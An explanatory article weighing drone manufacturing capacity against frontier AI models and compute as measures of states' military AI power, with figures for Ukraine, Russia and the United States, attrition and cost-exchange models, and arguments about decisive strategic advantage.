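# Drone and autonomy manufacturing capacity as an indicator of military AI power

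## What drone production figures measure

Military AI power is the advantage that armed forces gain from artificial intelligence, such as software that finds targets, steers weapons, sorts intelligence or helps officers plan. Nobody can measure it directly, so analysts rank states by an indicator, a measurable quantity that they treat as a proxy for it. The usual choice has been a country's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) and its compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run them). The war in Ukraine has increased support for another indicator, the number of cheap and increasingly autonomous drones that a country can build and replace. Others give most weight to an armed force's ability to pay for new technology and reorganize itself to use it.

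Models and drones need to be counted differently. Training a frontier model takes a very large data center and a budget that few companies have, but the owner can then copy the model at almost no cost. Building a cheap drone takes a workshop, some motors, a battery and a camera, and soldiers often lose the drone on its first flight. An army that fights with such drones needs a steady supply, so the debate is more about production than about how many drones a country owns.

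### The main kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers machines that cost from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions. At the low end is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, usually into the target. It costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. Ukraine began using FPV drones in 2023 to compensate for a shortage of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

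One-way attack drones also carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they strike, but the term usually refers to larger, long-range types such as the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds. Ukraine has its own long-range types, some with a range of more than 2,000 km. It makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukraine also uses interceptor drones to destroy Shaheds in flight. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian charity pays under $2,000 for each interceptor. Reconnaissance drones and bombers are meant to return and fly again.

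The Pentagon sorts all drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. According to *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* (Miller, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025), Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds, while a Group 5 aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper weighs more than 1,320 pounds and flies above 18,000 feet. A Reaper and an FPV drone each count as one unit in a simple national count.

A total means little unless one knows what it counts. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to its Middle East command that year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, about 1,300 one-way attack drones, and about a hundred boats and underwater vehicles.

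### Capacity, output, deliveries and stocks

Officials and journalists use "production" for several different quantities. Production capacity is what factories could make in a year if they had enough orders, money and parts, while output is what they actually made. Deliveries are what reached military units, and stocks are what those units and their depots hold at a given moment. Orders come before all of these and can far exceed them.

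Ukraine's figures show how far capacity can exceed output. In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, spread over more than 160 companies. Output of FPV drones in 2025 was about 3 million, according to Just Security, well under half of that capacity. *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports that the defense ministry put 2025 output of all drone types at more than 4 million. The difference between the 4 million and 8 million figures doesn't mean that production doubled, because the first is actual output of all types and the second is potential output of FPV drones alone.

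Money explains much of the gap. Deputy defense minister Serhiy Boev told a NATO conference that Ukraine would build 7 million drones in 2026 and that its strategy for the year would cost $120 billion. Kyiv expected to cover half of that from its own budget and EU loans and wanted allies to provide the rest, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Idle capacity helps Ukraine make its case to donors because it suggests that factories could produce more if they had the funding, so the government has a reason to state capacity generously.

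Deliveries can be lower or higher than output. Defense minister Denys Shmyhal expected the armed forces to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025). That figure agrees well with the output estimate, but he described only the "vast majority" of the drones as Ukrainian-made. Foreign donations also count as deliveries, and Britain alone promised at least 120,000 drones for 2026. Deliveries can also lag far behind orders. At one point in 2025, the state procurement agency had contracts for 1.52 million drones and had delivered 420,000, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's MoD sends 420,000 UAVs to the frontline* (2025).

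Armies keep the size of their drone stocks secret. Ukraine's stocks are probably small, because its soldiers want far more drones than they get. OSW's *Game of drones*, a study from a Polish state-funded research institute, cites an estimate that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs around 2,500. In a country at peace, by contrast, drones can pile up in warehouses while the enemy's jammers improve, so a large stock may become less useful each year.

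Even careful newspapers confuse these quantities. On 11 October 2026 Ukraine's defense ministry published procurement figures. Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026) reported that the procurement agency had in recent months ordered about 5.5 times as many drones of all types as in the same period of 2025. It also reported that FPV drone orders since January were already 54% above the total for all of 2025, and that FPV deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times their previous level. The Kyiv Independent ran Powers's accurate summary under a headline about a 370% jump in production, but the ministry had reported orders and deliveries, and growth to 3.7 times the previous level is a 270% increase.

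### The figures for Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Official figures for Ukraine's 2026 drone production rose during the year. In April the defense ministry put the total at a little over 7 million. In June President Volodymyr Zelensky forecast about 10 million by the end of the year and said the country could double that, according to Костенко (2026), in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that by 15 July he was describing 10 million a year as current production and saying that Ukraine would make 20 million. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) presented the same 10 million as a forecast in its headline and as capacity in its opening line. One plausible explanation for the jump from 7 to 10 million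 is that the ministry counted the drones it expected to pay for, while the president counted what industry could make. He was also speaking as Ukraine concluded a $1.1 billion drone agreement with the European Union, and he tied the next doubling to help from partners.

Two later estimates come from people with less at stake in the headline number. In an interview for *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (Stone, 2026), Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's effort to build up an American drone industry, said he expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small FPV drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports that in late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the year's FPV output at 8 to 9 million, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors.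 Neither man showed how he reached his number. Still, together with the October procurement figures, their estimates make it likely that Ukraine will build between 7 and 10 million drones of all types in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. That growth is believable because output had already risen from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024.

Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. Ukraine's General Staff estimated in April 2026 that Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). In May, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited a military intelligence figure of 7.3 million. Vladimir Putin claimed 1.4 million drones for 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance*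 (2026). If all these figures were right and counted the same things, Russian output would have nearly tripled in 2025 and would almost double in 2026. Ukraine's growth shows that such a pace is possible, but the Ukrainian figure for 2026 is an estimate of what Russia plans to build, and actual production may fall short.

Kyiv has an interest in how large Russia's drone program appears. Zelensky announced in September that captured Russian documents showed $12 billion of spending on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions for 2027, and in the same address he asked allies for tougher sanctions and more help with air defense (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Ukrainian commanders need accurate estimates for their own planning, but they don't have to publish them.

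A much smaller figure for Russia has also circulated since October. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000. The agency called the order a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defense, so the figure presumably covers long-range attack drones and excludes the millions of FPVs.

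The standard figure for the United States is also 100,000, by coincidence, and its origin is hard to trace. *Ukraine has become "drone superpower" and produces 4 million UAVs per year* (Haladei, 2025) cites a November 2025 Bloomberg report that the country makes about 100,000 military drones a year. Euromaidan Press' *Three years ago Ukraine bought Turkish drones*, covering the same report, attributed the number to "some estimates". In January, the trade site DroneXL (2026) drew on a column by a defense-technology founder to give "under 100,000" as the combined output of some 500 American companies, military or otherwise. By June, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece presented the figure as the country's capacity rather than its output. Nobody can check the figure against company data because most if not all American drone firms don't disclose their manufacturing capacity, as Miller and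 colleagues found.

The founder and the opinion writer were both arguing for more investment in American drone-making, and a low number helps that case. The order of magnitude is probably still right. Metz, who has every reason to dispute it, concedes that American output is a fraction of Ukraine's, and his program will have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027. The 2025 figures come to forty Ukrainian drones for every American one, but the two countries have been building different kinds of drones. Replicator, a Pentagon program for attritable drones (cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them), mostly bought larger and longer-range types for the Pacific, according to Miller and colleagues.

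| Country | Figure | What it counts | Who issued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Over 8 million a year | Capacity, FPV only | National security council |
| Ukraine | Over 4 million | Output in 2025, all types | Defense ministry |
| Ukraine | 7 million, later 10 million | Plan for 2026, all types | Defense ministry, then Zelensky |
| Ukraine | 8–9 million | Estimated output in 2026, FPV only | Yehor Firsov |
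| Russia | 7.3 million | Plan for 2026, FPV only | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Russia | Over 100,000 | Order for 2026, apparently long-range | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| United States | About 100,000 a year | Output or capacity, depending on who cites it | Unnamed estimates, through Bloomberg |

### Three tests of an indicator

A good indicator of military AI power is higher for states that have more of that power. Outsiders can check it, and it is hard to inflate, which matters because a government that knows others rank it by a number will look for the easiest way to raise that number.

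One difficulty with using drone production to measure military AI power is that production totals don't show how much AI the drones use. An FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way counts the same as one with terminal guidance, which is onboard software that flies the last stretch to a target a human has selected.

Production figures are hard to verify, especially for small drones. Many of Ukraine's came from makeshift home workshops, and the state buys most of its drones in secret. OSW reports that government contracts in 2024 covered 1.6 million drones at 114 billion hryvnias, of which only 15.4 billion went through open tenders. Spending isn't a reliable way to check the production count either. The contracts average about 71,000 hryvnias ($1,700) per drone, but dividing the industry's recorded 2024 sales of 42.9 billion hryvnias by its reported output of 2.2 million drones gives about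 19,500 hryvnias (less than $500). The contracts may include more expensive models, imports and drones for later delivery, but the gap is so wide that the count could still be far off.

Figures for long-range drones are easier to check because the country under attack counts the drones as they arrive. The Washington Examiner reported that Russia launched about 8,000 drones at Ukraine in April 2026. Over a year, that rate would be 96,000, close to the order of just over 100,000 that Ukrainian intelligence reported. Both figures reflect Ukrainian interests to some degree, but foreign journalists and embassies in Kyiv can roughly confirm a launch rate. No one can do the same for several million FPV drones along a front of more than 1,200 km.

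Capacity is the easiest figure to exaggerate because it can be claimed before any drones are built. Ukrainian officials have talked of making more than 30 million drones a year within several years, more than China, Russia and the United States combined, according to TechRadar. Output is somewhat harder to exaggerate, and deliveries are harder still, since a unit at the front knows whether its drones arrived. But a ministry can raise even an honest count of deliveries by buying dozens of small drones for the price of one long-range drone.

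Two existing trackers of technological competition avoid these problems by using other measures. One, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank focused on rivalry with China, assesses the commercial market. *Commercial Drones* (2025) rates China as the leader with high confidence and describes the trend as moving further in China's favor. Its evidence includes the market share of the Chinese manufacturer DJI, the drones that American state agencies buy, and the roughly $2.5 billion of venture capital that American drone firms have raised since 2022. Commercial sales are easier to verify than wartime output because a company cannot easily invent customers. But most of those customers are hobbyists, surveyors, farmers and fire departments, and the comparison covers only China and the United States.

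The Critical Technology Tracker, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of research papers in each field. It has put China first in the field that covers drones, swarming and collaborative robots. Anyone with access to a publication database can repeat the count. Researchers can raise their citations by citing one another, though it would take a great many of them to shift a whole country's share. The count is a weak measure of production because papers show where scientists are working on swarms and autonomy, perhaps years before any army has a product. A workshop in Ukraine can build thousands of FPV drones from bought parts without publishing any research, so Ukraine's production could double or halve without changing the rankings.

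## The case that cheap autonomous mass counts most

The argument for ranking states by drone output starts with the falling price of accurate weapons. For decades, accuracy was so expensive that armed forces had to choose between many weapons and accurate ones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that they no longer have to choose. He uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons that are cheap enough to use in very large numbers. If nearly every state can now get such weapons, the advantage should go to the states that can build the most of them and replace their losses.

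The economics blogger Noah Smith takes this view furthest, arguing in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (DeLong and Smith, 2026) that any armed force not centered on drones is already out of date. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) are more moderate. In *Stealth and Scale*, they expect cheap weapons to complement submarines and stealth aircraft, which can survive as long as the enemy can't find them.

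Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and at Airbus's defense division, makes this case in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026), published by the British defense think tank RUSI. He argues that if machines do most of the fighting, military power becomes the capacity to combine AI with robotics and "build the result at scale". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes a related argument about the civilian economy in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, published by Arab News. She writes about cars, delivery drones and factory robots but never mentions war, so her article doesn't directly support a claim about military power.

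### Precision has become cheap

In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to Horowitz and Schwartz. By the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft could hit individual vehicles and buildings, but only with satellites, surveillance aircraft, expensive munitions and highly trained staff. Few other countries could afford all this, and the United States kept a near-monopoly on long-range precision strike for about two decades.

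Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980. The US Army's portable receiver of that time cost as much, in today's money, as a typical house in Mississippi. Cameras, motion sensors and data storage also became far cheaper as manufacturers packed them into smartphones. As guidance became cheaper, armies put it on weapons that had been too small to justify the expense. Davis explains this with Jevons's paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal.

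By Davis's figures, one Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones. If one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys thirteen hits. Even if every Javelin hit its target, the drones would cost less per hit unless their success rate fell below about 0.8%. This comparison leaves out the pilots, ground stations and reconnaissance drones that an FPV unit also needs, but those would have to cost a great deal to make the Javelin cheaper per hit.

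T. X. Hammes, a strategist at the US National Defense University, predicted much of this before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020), he described a drone that a University of Virginia team 3D-printed in a day in 2014. It cost $800, including a phone for guidance, and could fly about 30 miles on its own. He estimated that a factory with 1,000 fast printers could make 100,000 drone bodies a day. Ukraine reached mass production more simply, mostly by assembling commercial parts, but he was right that drones would get cheaper.

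### Long wars use up stocks

In *The New Weapons of War*, a podcast interview, Lindsay and Horowitz discuss how American forces came to plan around one weapon for one window of one building, an approach that suited counterterrorism. Horowitz argues that a force fighting this way would quickly run out of weapons in a war against another major power. Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion in late 2024 that a war between the United States and China would consume most of both sides' munitions within weeks, and that the outcome would then depend on who could make more and get them to the front in time.

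The best evidence so far for this argument comes from the 2026 war with Iran. The United States and its Middle Eastern allies fired 1,700 Patriot air-defense missiles in the first five weeks, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine needs help against Russian missiles now. What more can allies do* (2026). Replacing them would take more than two and a half years at the American production rate of 650 a year. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) cites an estimate that the United States had used two thirds of its Patriot stock by the end of July. Production expands slowly even when money is available. Lockheed Martin (2026) delivered 620 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in 2025 and has agreed to raise its annual capacity to about 2,000 over seven years.

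Smith's figure for drone consumption is less reliable. He writes that Ukraine's use of FPV drones has risen from a few thousand a day to around 60,000. At that rate Ukraine would use 22 million a year, more than twice what it is likely to build in 2026. The figure may describe an exceptional day, or it may be wrong.

A rich country could try to avoid the problem by building a huge stock of drones in advance. A team at RAND, an American research institute, expects that robotic aircraft could sit in storage for years, like missiles, with only occasional tests. Small drones lose their value faster because both sides keep adapting. Ukrainian units sometimes wait months for equipment that is already outdated when it arrives, according to Just Security. A stockpile would save some production time, since airframes and motors probably keep well, but factories or workshops would still have to refit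 it with current radios and software.

### When numbers beat quality

Replacement matters less if a few excellent weapons can defeat any number of cheap ones. The RAND team tested this with the Lanchester square law, a First World War model of attrition. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the team's example, in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler aircraft, each one-ninth as lethal.

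The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at the enemy throughout the battle. Call the number of better aircraft A, the number of cheaper ones B, and the rate at which one cheaper aircraft destroys enemies k. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dB/dt = −9kA  and  dA/dt = −kB

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that B² − 9A² stays constant during the fight. At the start it is 950² − 9 × 300², or 92,500. Because this is positive, the side with the cheaper aircraft wins, with about 304 (the square root of 92,500) left when the last of the better aircraft is destroyed. A side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its quality, so a threefold advantage in numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in quality.

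The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At equal spending, the side buying robotic fighters would therefore have 4.7 times as many aircraft, enough to offset a quality advantage of about 22 to 1. AI matters to this argument because it replaces the pilot, so the aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or ejection seat, and the air force saves years of pilot training. In earlier wars, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total, but with autonomy it might spend less.

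The result depends heavily on the square law. If the aircraft met in a series of single combats, strength would grow only in proportion to numbers. The side with the cheaper aircraft would need 2,700 of them to match the 300, and a price advantage of 4.7 would be too small. The figure of nine is also uncertain. It comes from the German Me 262 jet fighter and its American propeller-driven opponent in 1945, and the RAND team treats it as roughly the largest advantage to expect against a capable opponent. But much larger mismatches do happen. Horowitz and Schwartz note that in 1991 the American-led coalition routed a large, experienced and well-equipped Iraqi army with fewer than 200 American deaths.

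Davis doubts that the square law describes attack drones, because they arrive in bursts, as missiles do. He prefers the salvo model that Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer, developed for missile battles between ships. In that model, the defender can stop a certain number of incoming weapons, and the rest do the damage. If a base can stop 100 drones at once, an attack by 110 produces 10 hits and an attack by 200 produces 100. Large numbers therefore also help in the salvo model, but whoever strikes first has a great advantage, and forces benefit from spreading out. A state with lower output could still win by striking first or improving its defenses.

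RAND's researchers present their work as a preliminary assessment, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's notice of *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They expect the organizational challenge of using AI in war to be as great as the technological one.

Some of Smith's evidence concerns skill more than numbers. In a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, a team of about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy mock-destroyed 17 armored vehicles in half a day. The NATO troops had parked their vehicles and pitched their tents without concealment. The team could do this with a few drones because it knew how to fight with them, so the exercise is weak evidence about output. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's essay with his own comments, agrees that a force that understands drones will wear down one that doesn't. He is unsure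 what happens when both sides understand them. Production would matter most in one possibility he raises, a static front like that of the First World War, where endurance depends on the supply of batteries, motors and chips.

### Civilian factories as a military reserve

A state doesn't need large military factories in peacetime if it can convert civilian ones. Hammes points out that the great powers did this in the Second World War, but that by 1990 weapons had become too complex for it. He expected 3D printing and robotics to make conversion possible again, because a factory could switch from a commercial product to a weapon by loading a different file. He added that governments would have to prepare the designs, train the troops and plan the transport beforehand.

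Ukraine increased its drone output roughly fivefold from 2023 to 2025, which shows that a country with a modest economy can expand production very quickly when the weapon is simple. Smith and Urbanski infer that China, with its far larger electronics industry, could expand production on a scale nobody else could match. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, according to Urbanski.

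Zhang attributes this capacity to Chinese officials, who have long advanced their careers by meeting investment and output targets, and to state banks, which kept lending to the industries they favored. The result is duplicated factories, thin profits and falling prices, which economists usually regard as waste. Zhang argues that this waste benefits AI by putting cheap machines into use where they can collect data. At least 45 Chinese localities have announced industrial parks for drones. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, has cut some prices by more than 20%, and its machines spray about a third of the country's farmland. Smith sees the same overcapacity as a way of driving rivals out of manufacturing before a war. Zhang's account does not require such a plan, but the factories would be available in wartime under either explanation.

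Estimates of how many drones China could build are very loose. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company makes autonomy systems for drones, told Smith that China could produce 4 billion FPV drones. Urbanski cites a "widely cited estimate" of nearly a billion armed drones a year. Neither shows a calculation, and Azhnyuk's number is exactly a thousand times the 4 million he gives for Ukraine. A billion quadcopters would need four billion motors and a billion warheads, which no civilian drone factory makes. China could very probably outbuild everyone else, but these numbers are too speculative to use in a ranking.

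Hammes, by contrast, argued that cheap weapons favor the United States over China and Russia because they help defenders, who can hide until they fire, and the United States is mainly defending allies in Europe and Asia. He was asking which side the weapons would help in battle, while Smith asks which side could make more of them. Both could be right. Taiwan might need far fewer drones to stop a landing than China would need to support one, in which case equal output would not mean equal power.

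The last step compares factories with AI models. Smith argues that in wartime, business software and chat apps will do little to defend a country that specialized in them. Horowitz makes a similar point in the podcast: "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons." Ukraine's experience supports this, since it has built millions of drones without a frontier AI company. A lead in models also can't replace ammunition.

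This shows that a state can fight with cheap precise weapons without the best models, but not that the best models add little. Horowitz himself expects AI to change war even more than precise mass has, and he thinks the outcome will depend on how well armed forces adopt it. Urbanski's definition of power includes AI, and he concedes that the United States leads in autonomy software, thanks partly to Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo. He also believes America's lead in frontier models has disappeared, but Zhang still places China behind.

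### The price of stopping a drone

The most quoted cost comparison in this debate comes from air defense. One night in March 2026, a two-person Ukrainian crew shot down 23 Shaheds with Sting interceptor drones, according to Just Security. A Sting costs about $2,500 and a Patriot missile more than $3 million, so one Patriot missile costs as much as roughly 1,200 Stings.

A cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an interceptor with the price of its target. The table uses prices from Just Security for Ukraine and from Horowitz for the Red Sea, where the US Navy defended ships against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

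| Interceptor | Target | Defender's cost for each dollar of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile, $3 million | Shahed, up to $50,000 | At least $60 |
| US Navy missile, $2 million | Houthi attack drone, $20,000–50,000 | $40–100 |
| Sting drone, $2,500 | Shahed, $50,000 | $0.05 |

These ratios assume that every interceptor hits. The expected cost of a kill is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of success, so at these prices Stings remain cheaper than the Shaheds they destroy as long as more than one in twenty succeeds. Expensive missiles cost more than the Shaheds they destroy even if every missile hits. Horowitz and Schwartz call using them against cheap drones "a losing proposition over time". The attacker can also tolerate heavy losses. If Ukraine stops 90% of the Shaheds, Russia spends about $500,000 for each one that gets through, still well below the $2 million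 that some American cruise missiles cost.

Interceptor drones also have an advantage in output. Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026, according to Just Security. At the Sting interceptor's price, a year of production at that rate would cost about $900 million, roughly as much as 300 Patriot missiles.

Just Security compares this with a shortage of Patriots. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced type, the PAC-3, in 2025, while Ukraine supposedly used about 700 in four winter months. The production figure is sound, but the consumption figure is probably a misunderstanding. According to European Pravda's *EU defence commissioner begins missile tour for Ukraine in Poland* (2026), Commissioner Andrius Kubilius said that Ukraine had "needed around 700" Patriot missiles over the winter, including the older PAC-2. An adviser to Zelensky said Ukraine had received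 about 600 advanced Patriot interceptors in four years of war, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Received Only About 600 Patriot Interceptor Missiles During War*, so it can't have fired 700 PAC-3s in one winter. The shortage is still serious, because Ukraine's needs for one winter exceeded a year's output of the PAC-3.

### Why unit price alone misleads

Just Security writes that a Patriot "does the same job" as a Sting, which is true when the target is a slow drone. But Patriots also stop ballistic missiles. Even 1,200 Stings could not do that, because ballistic missiles arrive far too fast for an interceptor drone to catch.

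Ukraine stops about 90% of Russian attack drones and 89% of cruise missiles, but it intercepted none of 29 ballistic missiles on the night of 5–6 July 2026, according to Chatham House. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reports in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* that the country stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, about 8% of the total. Ukraine has both the Patriot and the Franco-Italian SAMP/T to intercept ballistic missiles, but Chatham House credits only the Patriot with confirmed kills.

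It is fairer to compare the costs of different weapons against the same target. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, reports that destroying one jet-powered Geran, a faster Russian relative of the Shahed, costs between $2,000 and $4 million depending on the weapon. On this comparison, the case for the cheap interceptor is as strong as its supporters believe. But a defender also has to consider the value of what the drone would hit, so spending $3 million to save a power station can be sensible if nothing cheaper is within range.

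The same caution applies to the war with Iran, where the number of Patriots used doesn't show how many were fired at drones. Middle Eastern countries reportedly used more than 800 in the war's first days, at a cost of at least $2.4 billion. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the Pentagon soon took an interest in Ukraine's interceptors, some of which cost only $1,000. But Iran had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles as well as over 2,000 drones, according to Kyiv Post, and the missiles alone could account for most of the Patriots.

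Ballistic missiles fit the replacement argument well, although they are neither cheap nor drones. Russia makes an estimated 1,440 a year, more than twice the American output of Patriots, according to Chatham House. It fired 126 in July 2026, according to EUISS, slightly more than a month's production at that rate. *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in November the United States approved the sale of 500 PAC-3 missiles to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, with deliveries only after 2030. Production is deciding this contest too, but a drone count leaves out the weapons involved. Cheap interceptors help only indirectly, by saving Patriots for the missiles that nothing else can reliably stop.

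## The case that frontier models and compute count most

A drone factory adds to one kind of military strength, but a general-purpose AI model could add to several, because the same system can sort intelligence, look for flaws in an enemy's software, draft plans and help engineers design weapons. Some people who rank states by their frontier models also expect a large enough lead to decide the whole contest. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one big enough to allow complete world domination.

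Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for this view in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness. He argues that whoever leads in superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans, will dominate everyone else, and he thinks only nuclear weapons might compare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a more restrained case in *2028* (2026). It expects frontier AI to shape the military balance and wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic would gain commercially from the stricter controls it seeks on Chinese rivals, so its view of the lead's value needs independent support.

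### From a better model to a decisive advantage

The argument begins with the fact that AI models can be copied. An air force that wants a thousand more intelligence analysts has to recruit and train them, but if a model can do the work, the air force needs only enough chips to run a thousand copies. A better model can also be installed on every server where the old one runs, while a better drone design reaches the front only after factories have built new drones. Anthropic expects a government to field a new capability in targeting, swarm coordination or the discovery of software flaws "in weeks, not years".

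The larger gains would come from research. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If research moved ten times faster, a country two to three years ahead would have a lead worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks the American-led coalition had about that large a technological lead over Iraq in 1991, when it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31, although the two armies were of similar size.

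By the same formula, a six-month lead at ten times the normal speed is worth five years of progress, which is useful but far from enough to repeat the Gulf War. For leads this short, Aschenbrenner relies on a different mechanism. He thinks AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months, and that the first of these superior systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them before anyone had built new weapons.

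Even a quality advantage as large as the one in the 1991 Gulf War might not defeat a large enough force. Under the Lanchester square law, which the RAND team used for its aircraft example, tank losses of about 100 to 1 between equal forces imply a quality advantage of between 50 and 100 to 1. An opponent could cancel that with seven to ten times as many tanks. The estimate is crude, partly because aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks. Iraq could never have afforded that many tanks, but a country whose weapons cost a tenth as much as its enemy's might be able to afford a force that large.

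Aschenbrenner's other example is less convincing now. In 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted a reported 99% of them. In the 2026 war with Iran, the defenders used up Patriot interceptors far faster than factories could replace them. Superior technology had stopped one large attack, but defending against a long series of attacks also depended on how many interceptors were in stock.

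Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to complete dominance, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably overcome them. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But a nuclear state needs only a few surviving warheads to deter an attack, so the attacker would have to be almost certain that several untested systems would all work the first time. A rival that expected this could also build more missiles, hide them better or threaten to strike first.

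Aschenbrenner expects the leading country to end up with billions of drones because AI will have automated its industry. If he is right, drone output would be a late result of a lead in AI, and today's output would poorly predict who will have the most drones later.

### Compute as a measure

Every running copy of a model needs chips and electricity, so how many automated analysts or hackers a state can put to work depends on its compute. In this view, compute has the same role that production capacity has in the case for drones. Compute also limits how fast a country can train better models, since researchers need it to run experiments.

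By this measure the United States is far ahead. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, also rates chips and cloud computing as areas of clear Western dominance, but it credits that lead to a bloc that includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU. American AI relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, so this indicator also depends on foreign manufacturing.

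Compute is easier to check than FPV production, because chipmakers report sales to investors and a large data center is hard to hide. It is harder to decide whose compute it is. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which export law did not prevent at the time, according to Anthropic. Counting chips by location would attribute those chips to the host countries, and counting only Huawei's production would leave them out.

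China could also catch up. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could build good enough AI chips with older manufacturing methods and that electricity would come to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States' total capacity. Anthropic disagrees about the chips and points out that China still can't make advanced memory in large quantities.

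Most of this computing power belongs to companies and serves their customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes the leading laboratories as indispensable partners for states and as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right, because they understand the models best. Tallying national compute assumes that a government can use it when it needs to, an assumption that isn't necessary for drones the government already owns.

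### Targeting with Maven

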